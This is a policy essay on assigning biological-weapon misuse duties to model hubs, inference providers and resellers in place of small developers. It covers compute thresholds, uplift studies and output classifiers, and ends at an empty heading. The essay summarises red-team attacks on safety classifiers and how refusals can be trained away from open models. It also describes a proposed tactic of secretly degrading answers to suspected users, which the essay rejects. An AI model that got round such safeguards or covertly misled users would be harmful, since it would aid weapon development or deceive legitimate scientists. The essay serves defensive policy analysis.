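# Placing biological misuse duties on AI model hosts and API platforms instead of small developers

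## Who trains, distributes and runs an AI model

A host duty is a legal obligation on a business that distributes AI models, or runs them for other people, to take specified steps against their use in making biological weapons. Most rules that address this danger apply instead to the developer that trains the model, and usually only if the training run exceeds a certain size. The case for host duties starts from the fact that different companies may train, distribute and run a model, so the developer may have no part in answering a user's question.

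### One open-weight model, from training to an answer

The models at issue consist, in the end, of a very large set of numbers, the weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces good text, or good predictions about proteins, and it costs a great deal. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, single out the weights as the component that matters for governance, since anyone who holds them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. (Many people say "open source", which overstates it. Most such releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch.)

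A small company that trains a chatbot and publishes its weights picks the training data, tests the model, trains it to decline certain requests and writes a licence. It then uploads the files to a model hub, a site where developers post models for others to download. Hugging Face, where open models typically appear, held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. With the files, the company posts a page of documentation, called a model card, and perhaps an acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such policies are often missing or non-binding and that licences frequently conflict with them.

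Once the model is on the hub, somebody can download it, train it further on medical text and upload the result as a derivative model. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the example of Meditron, a medical version of Meta's Llama. Further training of this kind can weaken the original developer's safety training, even when the new data are harmless.

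Few people who want to use the chatbot will bother to install it. An inference provider saves them the trouble by running a copy on its own machines and answering customers' requests through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. An API reseller, or router, distributes its customers' requests among several inference providers. An application builder, such as a firm that sells a study aid for biology students, buys access from the reseller and builds the model into a product. When a student types a question, the application sends it to the reseller, which passes it to the inference provider. The provider runs the model and returns the answer by the same route. The developer takes no part in this exchange and may never learn that it happened.

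One company can have more than one of these roles. Hugging Face both distributes and runs models, while in Srikumar and colleagues' map of the chain, GitHub only shares files. The map has no separate place for resellers, which matters because a reseller stands between the inference provider and the person sending the request.

### The closed route and the private route

A developer can also be the host, keeping the model's weights secret and running it behind its own API, as with ChatGPT. Kim (2026) notes in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on policy for open-weight models and biosecurity, that every query to a closed model passes through an interface the company controls, so the company can log it, filter it and notice suspicious patterns.

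On the private route there is no such firm. A person downloads the weights from a hub and runs them on a computer at home or in an office, so no outside company sees the questions. Srikumar and colleagues note that many open models run on relatively inexpensive hardware. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that serving or further training the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so it is mostly well-resourced actors who can misuse them.

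Anyone who lacks the hardware can rent it from an infrastructure provider, a cloud company that supplies machines on which customers run software of their choice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a company can see. At a minimum, it has billing information and basic technical data on how the hardware is running. From these it can probably tell a training run from everyday use of a finished model, and it can count the computation. It cannot learn finer details, such as what data went into a training run, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Without that access, it also cannot tell whether someone has asked a model on a rented machine about a virus.

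| Actor | What it controls | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of an open-weight model | Training data, testing, safety training, the decision to release | Its own tests; after release, public traces and user reports |
| Model hub | Which files stay up, how easily people find them, who may download them | Uploads and registered accounts; nothing of what happens after a download |
| Inference provider | Which models it runs, filters on them, customer accounts | The text of requests and answers |
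| API reseller | Which customers it connects to which models | Requests in transit, and its own customers' accounts |
| Infrastructure provider | Who may rent machines | Billing, and the type and amount of computation |
| Application builder | The data, tools and instructions that the model receives | What its own users do |
| Developer of a closed model with its own API | All that an open-weight developer controls, and access afterwards | The text of requests and answers |

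"Host" covers the hub, the inference provider, the reseller and the infrastructure provider. A closed developer is also a host whenever it runs its model for customers.

### Why lawmakers count computation

A compute threshold is a rule that binds a developer only if training its model used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. Lawmakers have practical reasons to like such a rule, because a company can tell from its own plans whether the law will apply, and an official can later check the company's claim against the cloud provider's records. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the seconds they run, and a developer knows all of these before training begins. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second reach 10^26 after 10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116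 days.

Another advantage of a compute threshold is that it leaves small firms alone. Heim and colleagues, who want oversight of very large computing jobs, expect it to affect only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But the number of operations is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, and some capable small models, particularly biological ones, fall below the threshold.

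### Chatbots and biological AI tools

General-purpose chatbots are one of two kinds of model that worry biosecurity specialists. They answer questions in ordinary language on nearly any subject, and specialists fear that they explain, plan and troubleshoot for someone who could not otherwise make much progress. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does with the model than with the internet alone.

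The measurements point in different directions. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, collect them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy, too small to be statistically significant. The research institute RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable they were. A randomised study gave some of its 153 participants access to models from mid-2025 and found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. On biological tasks done entirely at a computer, however, a 2026 study found novices with a language model 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Help with reading and planning seems real, then, and help at the laboratory bench is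 so far unproven. (The laboratory study used models that are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.)

Developers train biological AI tools on protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological features. A tool that predicts how a virus might evade immunity is useful to people who design vaccines, but it could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen and a laboratory then confirmed that it worked. They cite a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools closely. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the ones they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open.

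The two kinds of model probably help different attackers. A chatbot can take a beginner through the basics, whereas a sequence design is useless to anyone who cannot test it. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes checking the users of biological tools, on the grounds that most designs need laboratory work before they have any effect and that laboratory work requires an institution or a formal collaboration. The second claim may be too strong, since a laboratory can exist outside any institution. Kim describes a suburban house in Las Vegas where police and the FBI found freezers, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid in January 2026, though AI played no reported part in that case.

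The kinds of model also differ in where a safeguard can go. A developer can train a chatbot to decline a request, but a genome model processes sequences and has no representation of its user's intent on which to base a refusal. Chan and colleagues conclude that for biological tools the safety burden moves outside the model, to choosing training data, screening outputs and controlling access. The Evo series of genome models is one of only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguards, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

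### The proposal, strong and weak

Host duties would fall on inference providers, model hubs, API resellers and infrastructure providers. They would cover any model, general or biological, that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, however little computation went into its training, and derivative models would count along with their originals. The duties themselves are these:

- screen requests and answers with a misuse classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks those that would help with a weapon;
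- verify customers, which means checking who a customer is and sometimes what the work is for;
- gate a risky model, so that only approved people can use or download it, or remove it;
- keep records of customers and their use;
- report suspected misuse to the authorities.

No single host could carry out every safeguard against misuse. Inference providers and resellers can screen requests because they receive the text. A model hub has no requests to screen when people only download a model, but it can restrict access to the file or remove it. An infrastructure provider can check customers' identities and keep billing records.

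The phrase "any model that could give substantial help" also leaves open who must test the models. Nobody knows whether the duties apply to a model until someone has tested it, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of standard capability thresholds among the present gaps. If the host must run the tests, its duty is much heavier than a filter and an identity check, but assigning them to the developer would mean that the developer still has a duty.

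The proposal has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, host duties replace developer duties, so a company or university group that trains a model and uploads it has no special obligations, and whoever distributes or runs the model carries them instead. In the weak version, hosts take on duties and developers keep theirs. The choice matters less for a firm such as OpenAI, which runs closed models behind its own API and would owe host duties either way. It matters most for developers who publish weights and run no service, as many small developers do.

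### Who has proposed what

None of the sources here argues outright for moving all biological misuse duties from small developers to model hosts and API platforms. The closest is *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It holds that some interventions work better at choke points downstream of the model, and that liability for downstream harm, or licensing, would probably do disproportionate damage to open developers. Together, these claims make up most of the case for moving all the duties, but the brief makes the first claim only about some interventions. Its further premise, that evidence of added risk from open models was quite limited, dates from 2023.

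Heim and colleagues want infrastructure providers to secure their systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and in some cases cut customers off. They explicitly present these duties as a complement to rules on developers, not a replacement. Their proposal also focuses on very large computing jobs, so it would do little about a small biological model on a few rented chips.

Srikumar and colleagues give the most detailed division of labour, which came out of a workshop that the Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. They list 15 measures and name one or more lead actors for each. Model providers, their term for developers, lead on 12. Hosting services lead on five: moderation of the models they host, channels for reporting incidents, penalties for users who break the rules, policies for withdrawing a model, and transparency reports. Moderation is the only one they lead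 alone. Hosting services are a secondary actor for monitoring misuse, although Srikumar and colleagues add that a service which runs models online should monitor their use because it has more direct control and visibility. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) welcomed the report as an important step, which is some evidence that one host found the division tolerable. The list covers harms of every kind and mentions biology only as a passing example. Later the same year, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) repeated that responsibilities should be spread across providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers.

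Chan and colleagues write specifically about biology. In their table of responsibilities, cloud and compute providers enforce access tiers and monitor misuse, while developers evaluate models before deployment, secure further training and decide on tiered release. Companies that make DNA to order, laboratories, funders and regulators have their own rows. The cloud providers' duties are therefore in addition to those of developers, and are described only briefly. The table also puts inference providers in the same row as companies that rent out machines, although inference providers see every request and the rental companies see only billing information.

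For biological tools, several authors prefer managed access, in which how much access users get depends on the tool's risk and whether they have been verified as legitimate. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on threats from weapons of mass destruction, sorts tools by risk level and sets criteria for who counts as a legitimate user. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that hosts rely on the vetting that universities and research institutes already do, instead of guessing a person's intentions from a series of requests.

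Others focus on hosts as a means of enforcement. Mark MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the United States to outlaw open models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that the ban could be enforced because users need either a hub like Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers, and the law can reach both. Copies already on private disks can be used without either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is sceptical of restricting weights but still includes liability for platforms that host "unattested" deployments, meaning those without proof of what they are running.

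### Responsibility follows control

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) clearly states the idea that connects these proposals. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and he favours open weights. He argues that a closed model concentrates control in one company while an open model divides it among several actors, so obligations should be divided the same way, with each actor answering for the choices it could have made differently. He compares this with drink-driving. States license drivers, set blood-alcohol limits and license bars, and in many of them a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm that follows.

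The comparison to a bar fits an inference provider, which receives each request, but fits a hub poorly because the hub has no further contact with users after they download a model. Buytaert himself asks distributors only to vouch for a model's origin and the integrity of its files, which is far less than the host duties listed above.

Developers control what a model can do, which is arguably what matters most. Tse and colleagues report that if a developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, the model resists later attempts to retrain it for harm much better than a model patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks in the studies they cite. The filtered model never learned the hazardous capability, so no one downstream can reactivate it. Hosts cannot do this filtering because they receive the weights after training. The developer also decides whether to release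 the weights, and a release cannot be undone. Chan and colleagues write that once weights are public, every safeguard that assumes a developer in control becomes unenforceable. Buytaert concedes that in the extreme case, where a model made catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

Tse and colleagues concede that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it at the time of use. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but researchers recovered a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. A model's abilities at the time of misuse therefore depend partly on whoever adapted it and whoever supplies it with data. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful changes after release as unsettled.

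By itself, the principle favours the weak version, since developers and hosts both control something that matters. The strong version also requires the premise that small developers' control over a model's biological abilities is too slight, or too expensive for them to use, to be worth a legal duty.

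## Why size thresholds miss some capable small models

A compute threshold is a good guide to danger only if dangerous models need large training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the training compute of many AI models and scores them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. A few of its entries show that training compute and capability scores have become only loosely related.

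| Model | Release | Weights | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Only Grok 4 was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Six months later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation, and anyone can download it. Epoch AI calls its computation estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and each score could be off by several points, but it would take a very large error to account for an 86-fold difference in computation.

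"Small" can describe a model's training run, its size or its developer. Kimi K2.5 had a small training run by the threshold's standard, but the model is so large that few people could run it at home. Large companies can also have small training runs. Z.ai trained GLM-4.7 with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, and the company has a market value of $65 billion, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests leading models. A compute threshold therefore exempts some wealthy companies along with the university groups it was meant to spare.

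### How a small training run produces a capable model

Better training methods are the most general reason. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

where active parameters are the weights that do work on each piece of text, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them on any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 operations then corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens. If all 235 billion parameters had worked on every token, the same text would have taken about 5 × 10^25 operations. So one design choice cut the count roughly elevenfold, though a model that used all its parameters would probably have been somewhat better.

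Developers have also trained their models on much more text relative to their size. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Training on more text takes more operations, but the finished model is smaller and needs less compute to run than an equally capable model trained on less text for its size.

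Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger and better, model. The larger model's developer has already worked out how to solve the problems, so the smaller model only needs to imitate the solutions. A regulator that counts only the smaller model's own operations misses all the computation that went into the larger one. Outsiders often suspect distillation but can rarely prove it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

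Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, may not carry over the hardest skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the leading US models by a wide margin at building software exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation is probably limited further in dangerous biology, because the smaller model gets no answer to learn from when filters on the larger model block a question. The smaller model would presumably still pick up general skill at reading papers and working out why an experiment failed.

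Further training of an open model takes even less compute, because another developer has already done the original training. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about biological risk. By the formula above, that takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly one eight-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. A regulator could also count the original model's training, but the total for gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.5 would still be far below the threshold.

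Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how much ability further training could add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible on biological tasks related to creating a threat. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its own "High" level of biological risk. Compared with other open models, it raised biological capability marginally at most. OpenAI was assessing its own release, but it did try to make the model dangerous. The comparison is now dated because Kimi K2.5 is level with o3 on Epoch AI's general index. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a 2026 model.

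The last route is specialised data. With the right data, a biological AI tool can do its narrow job well after a training run that a university laboratory can afford. Its capabilities depend heavily on which sequences it was trained on, and the number of training operations doesn't measure that.

### How far open and small models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the number of months since the best closed models reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. CAISI's estimates are longer. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as The National Law Review reports.

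Part of the difference may come from the tests. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside inference providers, which may run them in a degraded form. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate of the gap in general ability.

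Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models with 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matches closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from just under seven months earlier on the network attacks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026.

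None of this settles the question for biology, and UK AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. The only public estimate of the lag in biology is second-hand. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found that it was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but the test measures only compliance and level of detail, so it doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

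The lag between open-weight and leading models also matters less than it may seem, because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on how it compares with the best model at the time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that leading models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. They did up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do in general, the best of them passed the same baselines some time ago.

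Models small enough for a home computer are further behind, but not by much. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. On Epoch's index of general ability, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 145 in February 2026, slightly above Claude Opus 4 (143) and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (both 147). Those three were among the strongest closed models of mid-2025. These general scores may overstate a small model's ability in biology, which depends on a lot of factual knowledge that a small model has less room to store. Web search can supply some of the missing knowledge.

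### Biological AI tools

Most biological AI tools are trained with far less computation than chatbots. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program that predicts how proteins fold. It has 130 million parameters and took four weeks to train on eight graphics chips that were already outdated in 2023. That comes to at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, which would have cost about $10,000 on rented machines. A threshold of 10^26 operations is about 270,000 times higher.

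The drafters of the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, recognized this problem and set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. RoseTTAFold is still about 270 times below it. A lower threshold does cover the largest sequence models, but one low enough to cover a tool like RoseTTAFold would also cover a great deal of harmless academic software. Moulange and colleagues conclude that controls based on computation are impractical for most of these tools.

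Two difficulties would remain under any threshold. First, developers of biological tools are scattered across universities and start-ups in many countries, so a regulator would have to find them, and many developers could not afford serious compliance work. Second, there is no agreement on what makes a tool dangerous. Predicting a protein's shape is useful for almost everything in biology, including some work that a regulator would want to prevent.

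In a separate count published in January 2025, Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind in only about 3% of 375 biological models. The survey of 57 leading tools that Chan and colleagues cite is a risk index published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It found that 61.5% of the most worrying tools were fully open. That presumably means eight tools out of 13, a short enough list to make the finding easier to act on.

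Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to be a less effective safeguard for biological models than for chatbots. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces tests for biological models and applies them to ones whose developers had excluded hazardous data. Further training, or analysis of the models' internal states, could still recover some of the harmful capability, possibly because related sequences that the developers had no reason to remove contain much of the same information.

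Moulange and colleagues nonetheless expect the first people to misuse these tools to be well-resourced and technically competent, such as those in a state weapons programme or an existing research facility, because making and delivering a biological agent is still difficult. Host duties would probably do little to stop a state programme, which can train a model of this size itself.

### How much the models help in practice

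*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the laboratory trial of 153 novices. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. The investigators did not know who was in which group and had registered their analysis plan in advance.

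In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of the group without, or about four people compared with five. A secondary analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that a participant with a language model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a modest harm, no effect, or a large benefit. Nearly everyone in both groups failed, which made a difference on the main measure hard to detect.

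Work at a computer gives a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices using language models (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems for up to 13 hours each. Novices with language models beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the comparison favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

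Two other findings from the study are more relevant to small models. The language models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. And 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the safeguards on the closed models they mainly used. They would not find it much harder to get such information from an open-weight model without any filter.

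Both studies tested models from about mid-2025. Open-weight models have since caught up with those on general benchmarks, so the results are a rough guide to what a person can now download. The guide is only rough because no published laboratory trial seems to have used any 2026 model.

A sceptic would conclude from these results that it hardly matters if a compute threshold misses some small models, because those models are not very dangerous. On this view, the only trial at a laboratory bench found no effect, and making a weapon requires manual skill, materials and patience, which a chatbot cannot supply. The sceptic would add that computer-based tests reward knowledge that language models have plenty of, that no one has shown that high scores on them lead to anything in a laboratory, and that the people who could really use a protein design tool are already experts.

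Much of this seems right, and it should count against heavy duties on anybody. But the trial is weaker evidence than the sceptic suggests, because its upper estimate was a 2.6-fold gain. Novices will probably also get better at using these systems. And by the time a trial finds a clear positive result, the model tested will already be on many private disks.

More importantly, the sceptic's argument does not defend compute thresholds. If a model at the level of Grok 4 poses no serious biological risk, the law has no biological reason to bind its developer. If it does pose one, then so does Kimi K2.5, at least as far as general benchmarks can tell. The sceptic has an argument for fewer duties all round, and none for drawing the line at 10^26 operations. (A threshold may still make sense for other purposes, such as knowing who is training the largest models.)

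### Which models a host duty would need to cover

Judging by this evidence, three groups of models below the threshold matter. The first is the few general open-weight models that match the closed models of mid-2025 or later. The second is their derivatives, especially those with extra biology training or weakened refusals. The third is the few biological tools that specialists rate as most open to misuse. Nearly everything else on a model hub, including most of the biological tools in the RAND Europe survey, could be exempt from the duties.

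To find the general models, a host would need to test their ability in biology, and benchmarks for this exist. Zhang and colleagues note that the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical questions about difficult laboratory problems. A rule could use a known closed model as its reference, such as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic put under stricter safeguards partly because novices did notably better with its help in trials. The host duty would then cover any open-weight model that matched the reference on several private biology tests, however little computation its training took.

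Testers should measure what a model can do once it no longer refuses, because a model that refuses to answer would score badly, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The method that Wallace and colleagues used, further training aimed at the worst case, comes closest to this. Testers should also allow web search, which can fill gaps left by data filtering. CAISI's current biology test would not be suitable because it does not check whether the answers are right.

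Biological tools need separate tests, because a model that only processes sequences cannot answer a virology question. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* presents an early framework for such tests. Until they mature, a list of named tools, chosen by experts and revised every year or so, seems more practical than a test score.

Thorough tests of this kind are too expensive for a hub to run on every upload. The sensible shortcut is for a derivative to inherit the status of its parent model unless someone shows that it has lost the ability in question. Hubs would then need to know each upload's parent model, which uploaders do not always state.

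A threshold based on ability could be fixed or could move with the frontier. A moving threshold keeps the list short, but models would drop off it without having become any safer. A fixed threshold makes more sense if the concern is what a model can help someone do. But if Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware holds for biology, a threshold set at the level of the best models of mid-2025 would already cover some models that run on a single graphics card. The list would grow every year, and so would the work for hosts.

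## Screening requests to a hosted model

An inference provider receives the text of every request and answer, so on any model that a host duty covers, it can block the few exchanges that would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with their own closed models, and most of the public evidence on how well it works comes from Anthropic.

### What happens to one request

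When a customer sends a question to an open-weight model on a provider's machines, the provider can first run a check that takes little compute. In OpenAI's version, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a fast classifier decides only whether the content has to do with biology. Requests for computer code or a cover letter go straight to the model. Biological ones go to a slower classifier that uses more compute and estimates whether the exchange would help with a weapon.

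*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic supplies the rules the second classifier needs about what is dangerous. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes sample questions and answers of both kinds. Engineers add translations, paraphrases and known tricks for getting around safeguards, and train a classifier on all these examples. When a new danger turns up, they edit the list and generate new examples.

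The provider also checks the answer, since a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful reply. With each token, Anthropic's output classifier updates its estimate of how likely the answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set level. Cunningham and colleagues found that checking the question and answer separately missed some harmful answers because they look harmless without the question. Their newer classifiers evaluate the two together.

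*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that work inside companies, reports that when a customer's request fails a check, Anthropic returns a refusal code and no text, OpenAI rejects the call with a short explanation, and Google sends a standard message. Such filters ended 10 of the test's 13,500 runs, all on suspicious tasks and none on the harmless versions of those tasks. That is encouraging, but ten blocks are too few to give an error rate, and Anthropic's six were for hacking, not biology.

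After a refusal, the provider can log the exchange, review the account's other activity, ban the customer and, in a serious case, tell the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an overview from an association of large AI developers, explains that reviewing the whole account may reveal a person who is steadily collecting information for a weapon, even if no single question triggers the filter. The taxonomy also lists an experimental alternative to refusal, in which the provider secretly slows or worsens its answers to a suspected user. Unlike a refusal, this would not alert the user to try elsewhere. But a wrongly suspected scientist would receive bad information without knowing it, which seems a good reason to leave this method out of any legal duty.

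### Which steps work on any open model

| Step | What the provider needs | Does it work on any model the provider runs? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Safety training by the developer | No, and a derivative model may have lost it |
| Text classifier on question and answer | The text and a suitable classifier | Yes |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | The weights, and a probe trained for that model | Only after separate work on each model |
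| Logging and account review | Stored exchanges and stable accounts | Yes, unless a contract forbids storage |
| Report to the authorities | Staff to assess the case, and someone to receive it | Yes |

The case for host duties rests mainly on the text classifier. It works on text from any model, so a provider can put the same classifier in front of everything it runs, including a university group's model and a derivative whose maker has removed the refusals. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern models while they are in use, that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, while controls that the platform runs outside it can survive.

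Anthropic's results support this indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues cite the earlier experiments as evidence that the system's robustness depends more on the strength of the classifier than on the model behind it. But the models tested were all versions of Claude, which have their own safety training. An open-weight model that never refuses would give more plainly harmful answers, which are probably the easiest to catch. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

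A probe is a very small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. An inference provider could build a probe for each open model it runs because it has the weights, but a reseller that only passes text along could not. Each new model would need its own probe, and a probe built for one model might not work on its derivatives, so it would need fresh testing on each.

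### Accuracy and cost

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting past them. They invited 405 people, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One attempt looked like a success until the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An inspector would therefore have to test the whole service, since a good classifier is of little use if the software keeps sending text after an answer is flagged.

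That early version refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical one that screened for chemical weapons content. Claude refused over 95% of attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%.

The 2026 successor uses much less compute. A probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs.

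| Design | Computation (oldest design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

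A breach counts as serious here if a single method gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The savings in computation are large and probably real, but the ranking by security is less certain because it depends on counts as low as one and two. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also broke the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two tricks for hiding a request cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

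If the oldest design in the table added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest adds less than 1% and the design with two text classifiers adds 6% or 7%. Those figures are for large models, and a text classifier takes just as much compute when the model it guards is small. By the same rule of thumb that gives 8 billion operations, a classifier of 4 billion parameters adds about 15% to the compute used by a 27-billion-parameter model and doubles that used by a 4-billion-parameter one. A provider of small models would need a first check that takes very little compute, so that only a small part of its traffic reached the compute-heavy one.

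### Classifiers that a small host could adopt

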